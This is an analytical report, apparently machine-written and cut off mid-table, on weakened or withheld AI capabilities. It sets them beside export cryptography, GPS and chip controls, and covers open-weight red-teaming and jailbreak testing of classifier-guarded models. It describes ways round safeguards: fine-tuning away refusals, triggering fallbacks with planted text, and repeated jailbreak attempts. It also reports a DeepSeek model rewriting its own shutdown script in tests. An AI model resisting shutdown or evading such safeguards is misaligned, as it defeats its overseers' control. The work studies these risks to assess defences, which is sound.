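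OpenAI at first admitted people to Sora 2 by invitation and described this as part of its cautious approach. But invitations also limit demand for computing power, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. Commercial interests can favour either withholding or releasing a model or feature. Critics thought OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity, while competition may have encouraged the company to allow photos in Sora.

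What a developer says would end a restriction can help show why it was imposed. A safety restriction should end when tests or new safeguards show that the risk is acceptable, while the end of a legal restriction depends on the law and the end of a capacity limit depends on the supply of chips. OpenAI's conditions for voice cloning were specific enough for outsiders to compare with its later product, whose recorded consent meets the first condition. OpenAI also said it might revisit the limits on ChatGPT agent, but that statement included nothing outsiders could check.

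### When leaving something out reduces the risk

Withholding a feature reduces risk only if the harm depends on that feature. Withholding image input from GPT-4 could protect people's privacy, but it would have done almost nothing to reduce the risk from weapons, because OpenAI found that image input did not meaningfully change the model's abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Withholding features has the same limitation for most of the dangers that capability thresholds cover, because a model can give much of its help with biology or hacking as plain text or code.

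Tools matter more for hacking, since a model that can run commands can test an attack and correct its mistakes. But a developer that sells access through an API can't reliably withhold a terminal, because a customer can write a short program that runs the model's commands on another computer and returns the results. Someone using only the chat window can copy the commands by hand, although this is much slower. Users can also easily replace a memory feature by saving notes and pasting them into the next conversation.

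How well a restriction works therefore depends partly on whether the user wants to get around it. Disabling memory in ChatGPT agent protects users from an outside attacker, and most of them have no reason to recreate a risk to themselves. A ban on photos in Sora protects other people from the user, who can switch to a different video generator. Withholding the same tool can be a strong safeguard against accidents and hijacked agents but a weak one against a customer who wants to attack someone.

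Withholding a feature that users can get elsewhere at most delays the harm, and the length of the delay depends on other developers. The full-size GPT-2 was unavailable to the public for about six months, even though training a copy cost only $50,000. Frontier models now cost far more to reproduce, so most students and small groups can't copy them, but a competitor already training a similar model may release it with the feature included.

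## Weakened export versions of other technologies

For decades, governments and manufacturers have offered weakened versions of dual-use technologies to foreigners or civilians and kept the full versions for themselves. They have done this with encryption software, satellite navigation, AI chips and military equipment. In each case the result depended on which parameter they lowered, who could raise it again, what alternatives buyers had, and what drawbacks the weakening had.

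### Export-grade cryptography

In the early 1990s, the United States regulated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies selling encryption software abroad generally had to limit the secret key to 40 bits. In 1995, Netscape developed SSL, the predecessor of TLS, to protect web connections. SSL offered strong encryption to Americans and weak "export" modes to everyone else.

An attacker with no better method has to try keys one by one. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values:

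2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12

2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38

At a billion keys a second, trying every 40-bit key takes about 18 minutes, while trying every 128-bit key takes about 10^22 years.

The 40-bit export limit was meant to protect everyday messages while letting the US government break the encryption. But others could soon break it too. In August 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit Netscape session in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

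Foreign users could also get around the limits on encryption strength. Netscape's export browsers contained the strong encryption code but used it only with approved sites such as banks, and a free Australian program called Fortify switched it on for every site. Other Australian programmers published SSLeay, a free encryption library with full-length keys. The rules therefore held back American software companies without keeping strong encryption from anyone determined to have it. The government loosened the rules for mass-market and open-source software in 2000, according to the slides *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*.

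Many web servers kept the export modes anyway. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) explains that this seemed harmless because browsers and servers would choose strong encryption whenever both supported it, almost no servers were thought to offer the weak modes, and breaking a key for every connection would take too much work.

In March 2015, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which showed that all three assumptions were wrong. The export modes also limited RSA keys to 512 bits. A browser and a server use these keys to agree on a secret. An attacker between the two could change the browser's opening message to request an export mode, and the server would reply with a 512-bit key. CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) describes a bug that made many browsers accept this key even though they had not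 asked for it. The attacker could then factor the key (find the two prime numbers behind it) and decrypt the traffic.

Factoring a 512-bit key took hours and cost as little as $100, according to Feisty Duck, and some servers reused the same key for a long time, so one factorisation could expose many connections. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reported that more than a third of sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable. The FREAK researchers' report, reproduced by Vulners, lists the US National Security Agency's website among those that still supported the weak modes.

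Logjam followed two months later. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a flaw in TLS itself. It let an attacker force connections to use the export version of Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on a secret. Many servers used the same few prime numbers, so an attacker could do most of the computation once and then break individual connections quickly. After spending a week on the computation for the most common 512-bit prime, Adrian and colleagues could downgrade connections to 80% of the servers that supported this export mode.

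The weakening therefore harmed Americans as well as foreigners, 15 years after the government had relaxed the rules. The danger came from keeping a strong and a weak mode in one system, with a switch that an attacker could operate. AI services that fall back to a weaker model also have a switch, and an attacker might want to trigger it, though their designers worry mainly about users who try to avoid the fallback. For example, someone could plant text in malware to set off the classifier, so that a defender who asks for an analysis of the malware gets the weaker model.

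### GPS Selective Availability

A GPS receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites, converts the times to distances and calculates its position. Until May 2000, the US military deliberately varied the timing of the civilian signal, a practice called Selective Availability. The signals travel about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a clock shift of 300 nanoseconds changed a measured distance by about 90 metres. Civilian users could expect a horizontal position accurate to within about 100 metres 95% of the time. Military receivers had secret keys that let them remove the error.

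Civilians found a way around this that required no secret key. The error in a satellite's signal was almost the same for every receiver in an area. A fixed station that knew its own position could therefore measure the error and broadcast a correction:

correction = true distance from station to satellite − distance the station measured

corrected distance = distance the user measured + correction

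This method, called differential GPS, often brought the error below five metres. That was better than civilian GPS without Selective Availability, because the correction also removed most of the error caused by the atmosphere. The user needed a second radio receiver and had to be near enough to a station. The US Coast Guard built a network of these stations for shipping, which corrected the error that another part of the government had added.

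The weakened signal also hampered the military. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, American forces had too few military receivers and bought thousands of civilian ones, so the government temporarily turned Selective Availability off. President Clinton ended it permanently in May 2000, which immediately made civilian GPS roughly ten times more accurate. By then the military had shown that it could deny GPS to an enemy in a particular region without degrading the signal worldwide.

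Selective Availability resembles the arrangement for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The same satellites served all users, only some users had a key, and the operator could change the restriction at any time. Users without a key got around it by correcting the degraded GPS signal for an error that someone else had measured. That method does not work on a model that blocks requests, because a refusal contains no answer to correct. If a service secretly weakens its answers, as Anthropic first planned for requests about frontier AI development, a user could correct them only by already knowing what a good answer looks like.

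The end of Selective Availability is more instructive for AI. Once the military could deny GPS to an enemy more selectively, it no longer needed to weaken the signal for everyone. Better classifiers and user checks could similarly let an AI developer loosen a broad restriction, as Anthropic did when it replaced Fable 5's first biology classifier.

### Nvidia's chips for China

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that fall just below the limits. Three parameters matter most. Compute is how many calculations a chip can do each second. Interconnect bandwidth is how fast chips exchange data, which is important when thousands of them train one model. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip reads its own memory, which often limits how quickly a trained model can produce text.

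US rules measure compute as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

Nvidia's *A100 datasheet* lists 312 trillion operations per second. With 16-bit numbers, that gives a TPP of 4,992.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
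| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 (for China) | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 (for China) | about 2,370 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 |

The 2022 rule covered only chips that reached both a TPP of 4,800 and an interconnect speed of 600 GB/s, so a chip that fell below either threshold was exempt. Nvidia made the H800 by slowing the interconnect without reducing the compute. The chip was on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it, according to Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. Buyers could not restore the interconnect speed, but the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, wrote special software to make up for the slower connections.

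Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* reported that in October 2023 the US government removed the limit on interconnect speed and restricted compute and performance density (compute relative to chip area). Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) interpreted this as a warning to chipmakers against designing high-performance chips for China, because the rules would be updated to cover them.

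Nvidia still designed another export chip, the H20, with less than a sixth of the H100's compute, just below a limit of 2,400 on total processing performance (TPP). But the H20 kept the H100's full interconnect speed and had faster memory. The rule no longer limited interconnect speed and had never limited memory speed. The Institute for Progress calculated that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference (running a trained model).

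Most of that advantage comes from the H20's faster memory. To produce each token for a single user, a chip has to read all the weights the model uses. If these take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them at most 57 times a second and the H100 48 times. The advantage shrinks or disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because each read of the weights can then serve several users and compute becomes the bottleneck. Still, inference had become more important since 2022, as developers were using it to generate training data, run reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer before answering.

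A buyer could also make up for weak chips by using more of them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion by early 2025, according to the Institute for Progress. Those chips have about as much raw compute as 195,000 H100s, although the larger number would use more electricity and be harder to coordinate.

According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the government then halted H20 sales in April 2025, reversed the decision in July, and announced a 15% fee on the sales in August. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion after the halt, largely for chips it could no longer sell. China, meanwhile, was becoming less willing to accept weakened chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, a later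 chip for China.

In December 2025, President Trump allowed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an unmodified chip from the generation before the company's best. A more powerful chip designed for China, the B30A, with a TPP of about 30,000, was still barred, according to MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, set out the terms in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Memory bandwidth was now a criterion, but the limit was well above the H200's bandwidth.

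Few of these chips reached China at first. US officials approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records marked them "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia gave no reason, but the Chinese government had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong.

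Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the data centre will provide more than a certain amount of compute to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. The rule also removed a January 2025 export control category for AI model weights.

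Experts disagree about whether the weakened chips served their purpose. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei cannot fill the gap left by Nvidia and that this shows the controls are working. In 2025, the Institute for Progress estimated that Huawei's newest chip had about 60% of the H100's inference performance and expected parts shortages to limit production. Critics reply that the controls encourage China to build its own industry. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that domestic chips had already cornered the Chinese market. DeepSeek's success mainly shows that slowing the interconnect was a poor choice of restriction. It is weak evidence against chip controls in general, because its H800s had all of the H100's compute.

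AI developers face the same difficulty in choosing which abilities to reduce. Opus 5, for example, was worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits but could still take over weakly defended test networks. Reducing one ability limits the danger only if the remaining abilities aren't enough to cause the same harm.

### Export fighters and thermal cameras

In 1980, the Carter administration encouraged American companies to develop a fighter for export that would be less capable than the US Air Force's own fighters. General Dynamics built the F-16/79, an F-16 with an older and less powerful engine. Northrop spent more than $1 billion, mostly its own money, on a light fighter that became the F-20. Neither company sold any. The Reagan administration let more countries buy the standard F-16, and they preferred it.

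The Soviet Union had more success with weakened exports, partly because its customers had less choice. In the 1970s it sold several Arab countries the MiG-23MS, a version of its MiG-23 fighter with the short-range radar of an older aircraft and no medium-range missiles. The buyers could not easily add the missing equipment, which only the Soviet Union made. Egypt later changed sides and gave some of its MiG-23s to the United States, but the Americans could not learn about the full version's radar from the MiG-23MS because it did not carry one. Reducing a model's capabilities in the weights themselves protects an AI developer in much the same way, because someone who steals those weights gets only the weakened model.

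Thermal cameras form images from heat and have both civilian and military uses. Under export rules that the United States shares with many of its allies, many of these cameras avoid stricter licensing if they record no more than nine frames a second. Nine frames a second is enough to inspect a building for missing insulation but makes it hard to aim at a moving target. A car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 2.2 metres between frames at this rate, compared with 0.33 metres at 60 frames a second.

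Frame rate is an unusually good parameter to lower because many harmless uses don't need a high one, though the limit does hurt drone pilots and others who want smooth video. AI developers rarely find such a clear way to separate harmful uses from harmless ones. One of the closest equivalents is the distinction between finding software flaws and exploiting them, but legitimate security testers need to do both.

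The limit is less effective when competitors don't apply it. Chinese companies such as InfiRay sell small thermal cameras for phones that record 25 frames a second. Manufacturers also sometimes set limits in software, which users can change. In 2013, hobbyists found that the FLIR E4, a cheap thermal camera, had the same sensor as a model that cost several times as much. They altered the camera's software to raise its resolution from 80 × 60 to 320 × 240 pixels. FLIR had limited the resolution for commercial reasons, but the example shows how easily users can restore an ability the hardware still has.

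### Measuring, copying and changing a model

The January 2026 chip rule requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from every shipment. This works because chips of the same design perform alike, and even a skilled buyer cannot push a chip beyond its peak speed. A model's test score, however, is only a lower bound on its capability, because users may elicit more than the testers did. A regulator therefore could not write a rule for help with biological weapons that was as exact as a limit on a chip's total processing performance (TPP).

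Encryption is a closer analogy, since a developer can calculate how many keys an attacker must try. But attacks still become easier over time. In 1999, researchers needed several months and about 300 computers to factor a 512-bit number, and by 2015 anyone could do it in hours. A published model's resistance to retraining will probably also weaken as computing gets cheaper, even if the original tests were sound.

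Governments can also control the quantity of chips. The January rule caps a product's shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers, and smugglers have to buy and move every additional chip. But a single stolen copy of a model's weights can supply any number of users, so limiting the number of copies sold would not limit how many people use the model. A hosted model is more like chips, because the company can count the requests it serves and cut them off.

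Software is also easier to change than hardware. The owner of an H20 chip can't add compute to it, and the owner of a MiG-23MS needs a new radar to upgrade it. Refusal training is more like the software limit on the FLIR camera, while filtering the training data is closer to leaving out the radar. But once one person has retrained a downloadable model, everyone else can copy the result, whereas each aircraft has to be rebuilt separately.

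Export controls also divide customers mainly by country, which a seller can usually check for a physical shipment. An AI developer wants to divide them by intention, but two users with opposite intentions may send the same request. Even country is hard to check when customers use a technology remotely, either by renting chips abroad or by using a model through resellers that hide where requests come from.

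## Releasing the weights of a reduced version

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot enforce the barriers it could place around a hosted model. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, in a test by the research organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time with them off. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights does so without those filters.

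The developer also can't undo the release, because old copies keep working even if it publishes a corrected model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes publication as the point where developers lose control. The developer therefore has to find out before release how well the reductions built into the weights withstand retraining.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

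OpenAI published the most detailed test of this kind in August 2025, when it released the weights of two text-only models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It had filtered dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material out of the pretraining data, roughly halved several other biology datasets, and trained the models to refuse dangerous requests.

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often a model refused. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that these figures describe the model as released, which a determined attacker would retrain. The OpenAI team therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They compared the result with other open models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its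 High threshold.

Their imagined attacker has technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars. The attacker can't train a comparable model from scratch.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general science questions held up. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and in-house collections. They also had o3 insert mistakes into laboratory procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them, because it trailed human experts most at this task.

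For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, contest problems in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a terminal with hacking tools and could search the web, except for sites that showed the solutions. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

### What the retraining achieved

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
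|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on making a biological threat | 20% | Above | Below |
| Practical knowledge seldom written down | 80% (experts' most common answers) | Below | One point above |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below |

The results on the long questions show that refusals do little to protect an open model. The version OpenAI released scored zero because it refused to answer, but the retrained version scored higher than the experts. In separate tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser.

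Retraining improved hacking ability much less. Any gain on the professional challenges was within the margin of error, and no model could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, and practice on hacking problems did not fix these.

An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect of repeated attempts with this formula:

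share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α measures how much repeated attempts fail in the same way. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a lower α means that each retry helps less. From the measured scores, they calculated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but an intruder in a live network would risk being noticed.

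OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model was below High in both fields, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

The reduction in biology data seems to have contributed little to this result. OpenAI's o4-mini had similar general ability and was trained without halving its biology data, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering out the most dangerous documents, but it suggests that gpt-oss stayed below High mainly because it was a weaker model overall, and that a more capable model with the same reduction might reach High.

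### The external reviewers

OpenAI showed its method to SecureBio, METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang before the release. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. In response, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and tried more elaborate software for running the model. It declined to use that software in every test because it expected little further gain.

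The main unresolved complaint was about the threshold for a High rating. METR (2025) noted that o3 had already beaten expert scores on three of four biology tests, so a High rating seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not disclose them or its reasoning. Outsiders can therefore check that the retrained model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the High threshold.

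The review was also narrow, because OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review METR's statement before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and final papers, but says its conclusions did not change.

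### Attackers the test left out

OpenAI imagined an attacker with a million dollars, about 20,000 times the cost of one attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. But O'Brien and colleagues gave their attacker the documents that the filter had removed, while OpenAI did not, so its test was a weak check on what an attacker with those documents could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further pretraining on them might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than reinforcement learning did.

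The hacking data had gaps too. It covered cryptography puzzles well but included no real, previously unknown flaws. The team used fairly simple software around the model, although other researchers had gotten better results by dividing work among several copies of a model.

The test also considered only one attacker working from OpenAI's release. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate research and publishes the new weights. A later attacker could start from that improved version for free. OpenAI's definition of the threat excluded this case.

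### Why a result can expire

The means of exploiting a published model improve over time, even though its weights stay the same. Computing gets cheaper, agent software gets better, and attackers can train the old model on answers from newer, stronger ones. In August 2025, o3 had the highest score on TroubleshootingBench but was still below the experts' 36.4%. A year later, Astra scored well above the experts. OpenAI's team had used o3 to write training exercises for gpt-oss, and an attacker today could use a much better model to do the same.

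A developer can retest a hosted model and withdraw it if the result gets worse. Once the weights are public, retesting can reveal that the danger has grown, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model. The original test would therefore need to leave a margin for years of progress, and that margin is hard to set when the threshold is unpublished.

OpenAI relied on the same worst-case estimate for its later gpt-oss-safeguard models, which classify content according to a written policy. It reasoned that the estimate still applied because it had fine-tuned these models without additional biology or cybersecurity data. That is a good reason to think the new training added no dangerous knowledge, but it does not account for better ways of attacking the underlying model developed since the first test.

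### What developers tested in 2026

The American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026. The company tested versions with refusals suppressed, ran its own fine-tuning study to find the worst case, and gave four outside organisations early access. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concludes that the model offers no material uplift beyond existing open models, but does not give the underlying scores for biology and hacking. It does report refusal tests, including FORTRESS, on which Inkling scored 78.0% on hostile prompts and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%. The difference matters to a business choosing a chatbot, but an attacker can remove the refusals.

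The hardware needed to run Inkling limits casual misuse. Even the compressed version requires about 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. But this is no obstacle to a well-funded group, and others can rent the chips.

Outsiders often have no test results for Chinese models. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31. Only nine of those had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run private tests. Digitimes relayed a report in 2025 that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. CAICT, a Chinese research institute, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and placed nine at medium risk, but most of the institute's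 reported test results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

Moonshot was unusually open in publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking scores with and without its reductions. Those scores don't show how much retraining it would take to close the gap.

DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that requires separate approval for a hosted service and for open weights. The policy assigns each model one of three tiers in each of four fields: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

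| Tier | Ability in the field | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against the company's red lines, mitigations and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | As for L2, with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

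Because the tiers apply to each field separately, DeepSeek could in principle publish a model that leads in programming but falls in a low tier for biology. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

The risk tier a reduced version receives depends on how DeepSeek tests it. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that open-weight candidates must undergo tests without service-level safeguards. This removes the classifiers but not the refusal training. Unless the testers also retrain the model, refusals or weak unlearning could mask its underlying ability and put it in too low a tier. The policy sets no fixed numerical limits and does not commit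 DeepSeek to publishing its full analysis of safety margins, according to ChinaTechNews.

### Marginal risk and small steps

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek judge a release partly by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of models people can already download. If an equally capable model is already public, an attacker gains little from a second one. This argument is stronger because released weights cannot be recalled, so the earlier model will remain available whatever the next developer decides. Defenders can also run an open model on their own machines, and researchers can study its weaknesses directly.

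OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests. If anything, the comparison overstated what gpt-oss added, because the team did not retrain the other models or give them the same tools. SecureBio compared the retrained gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528 and found gpt-oss generally better. While the work was still under way, two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out, and OpenAI judged them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. The release would have slightly advanced what the best open models could do in early summer, but by August it no longer clearly did so, though gpt-oss was no less dangerous.

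The same reasoning can justify a long series of releases that together add a great deal of risk. Suppose that the best open model scores 60 on a danger test, the threshold is 80, and each developer accepts an increase of 3 points as marginal. The seventh release would score 81. The crossing may go unnoticed, because the margins of error on such tests are often several points wide. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

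Open models also help developers build later models. Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models in Inkling's final training phase, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A released model's own test scores don't measure its contribution to later models.

The baseline has risen quickly. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026, the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched the agentic abilities of models such as Claude Opus 4.8. At the time, Anthropic was using Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable 5.

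A gradual rise need not be dangerous if defences improve at the same rate. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues for widening access in stages, from monitored use to hosted fine-tuning and then to open weights, so that defenders can prepare. The company can still revoke access until it releases the weights. It calls a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and also considers whether a release makes existing abilities easier to use. It has not yet specified what evidence would justify each step.

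It is uncertain whether defences are keeping up. After a wave of serious software flaws was disclosed in October, Nathan Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, asked in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) whether he had underestimated the danger. The disclosures don't show that open models were responsible, and defenders found some of the flaws in order to fix them.

The marginal argument is convincing for one developer deciding whether to publish a model no better than those already available, but it is a poor rule for all developers together because each release becomes part of the next one's baseline. DeepSeek's tiers have this weakness at L1, because once any company publishes a stronger model, models just below it need no red-line analysis. The closed models that define L3 are also improving, so the same ability can drop from L3 to L2 and eventually to L1. Only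 a limit that stays fixed as other models improve would stop the increases from one release to the next from adding up, and it would have to apply at every tier.

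## Measuring the risk of a version served behind safeguards

OpenAI estimated the danger of gpt-oss by attacking the same weights that the public would download. A hosted version such as Claude Fable 5 is harder to assess because its risk depends on how often harmful requests get past the classifiers, which depends on who is trying and for how long.

### From the full model to the released version

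In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic inferred Fable 5's cyber risk from Mythos 5, the full model, and Opus 4.8, the fallback that handles flagged cyber requests. Because the classifiers triggered consistently in all of its hacking tests, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks and gives no uplift beyond it. It therefore published no separate hacking scores for Fable 5. In September, Anthropic made the same argument for Fable 5.1, which still sent flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 although the more capable Opus 5 was available.

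A simple formula expresses this inference:

U = (1 − b) · U_fallback + b · U_full

Here U is the uplift from the released version, U_fallback and U_full are the uplift from the fallback and the full model, and b is the share of harmful tasks that get past the safeguards. If b is 0, the released version is as risky as the fallback. If b is 1, it is as risky as the full model. The added risk is:

U − U_fallback = b · (U_full − U_fallback)

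How low b needs to be therefore depends on how far apart the two models are. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 produced 2 full exploits in 410 runs and Mythos 5 produced 132. Using these counts as a rough measure of uplift gives the following estimates for the released version:

| Share of tasks that get through (b) | Expected full exploits in 410 runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.7% | 3 |
| 5% | 8.5 |
| 50% | 67 |

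A b of about 1.5% would double the fallback's count. On the Firefox test, where Opus 4.8 produced 22 full exploits and Mythos 5 produced 221, b would have to be about 11% to double the count.

The value of b also differs between kinds of harm, because the classifiers cover only certain subjects. In a general test with harmful requests from 16 policy areas, Fable 5 responded harmlessly 96.9% of the time and Mythos 5 97.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

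For harm that a model might cause on its own initiative, Anthropic describes Fable 5's behaviour as a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's. Few sessions fall back to Opus 4.8, so the mixture is almost entirely Mythos 5, and the safeguards against misuse do little to reduce the risk of such harm.

### What 407 flags in 410 runs show

The classifiers missed three ExploitBench runs, which gives a b of 0.7%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be 0.15% to 2.1%.

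But the runs covered only 41 flaws, with ten runs on each. If all three misses involved the same flaw, the classifiers were weak on one flaw in 41, and the true share of such flaws could be as high as 13%. Anthropic does not report which flaws the misses involved. The misses could also be harmless, if the model gave up in those runs before doing anything suspicious.

The test also asked openly for an exploit, whereas an attacker would disguise the purpose, try again after a block and learn from each failure. Because b depends on the attacker's effort, e, it is better written as b(e). ExploitBench measures b(0), the share that gets through when nobody tries to deceive the classifiers. A high b(0) would show that the safeguards are useless, but a low b(0) is little evidence of how much would get through after a week of skilled work.

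The formula treats a flagged task as if the fallback had done all of it, but the full model had already worked for an average of 27 turns, out of a limit of 300, before the task was flagged. If the fallback continues the same conversation, it can use whatever the full model worked out. Anthropic does not report how much progress the full model had made by that point. Running the benchmark on Fable 5 with the fallback switched on would have measured U directly, including any head start from the full model's work.

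### What 2,000 failed submissions show

Before the launch, Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan paid people to look for jailbreaks. In a private competition, participants made 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 and none succeeded.

If each submission had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of 2,000 failures in a row would be:

(1 − p)^2000

This is below 5% when p is above about 0.15%, so the result would rule out higher success rates with 95% confidence. But even a rate of 0.15% could be enough for a persistent attacker. Someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once:

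1 − (1 − 0.0015)^1000 ≈ 0.78

The submissions were not independent, because one person's attempts tend to be variations on a few ideas. If 20 people made 100 submissions each, and each person's skill determined whether they could get past the safeguards in 100 tries, the competition would have produced 20 independent failures, not 2,000. Up to 14% of equally skilled people could then still succeed.

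The attempts also differed from real attacks. Anthropic notes that participants had no API access, so they could not automate their attacks heavily. They also could not return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. The competition was short, and identity checks limited how many people took part. These restrictions make the safeguards look stronger than they are. But participants had permission to attack, so they did not risk losing their accounts as real attackers do.

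A larger public competition used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. It received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took around 1,000 hours in total. That is about 36 seconds per attempt, or six months of full-time work for one person. Two attempts succeeded, both on simpler tasks with legitimate uses, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. The hours are a better measure of the effort spent on testing than the number of attempts, because a careful attack can take days.

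### Longer and more skilled attacks

Other testers made more sustained attempts before the launch. Some worked on Fable 5, and others worked mainly on Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
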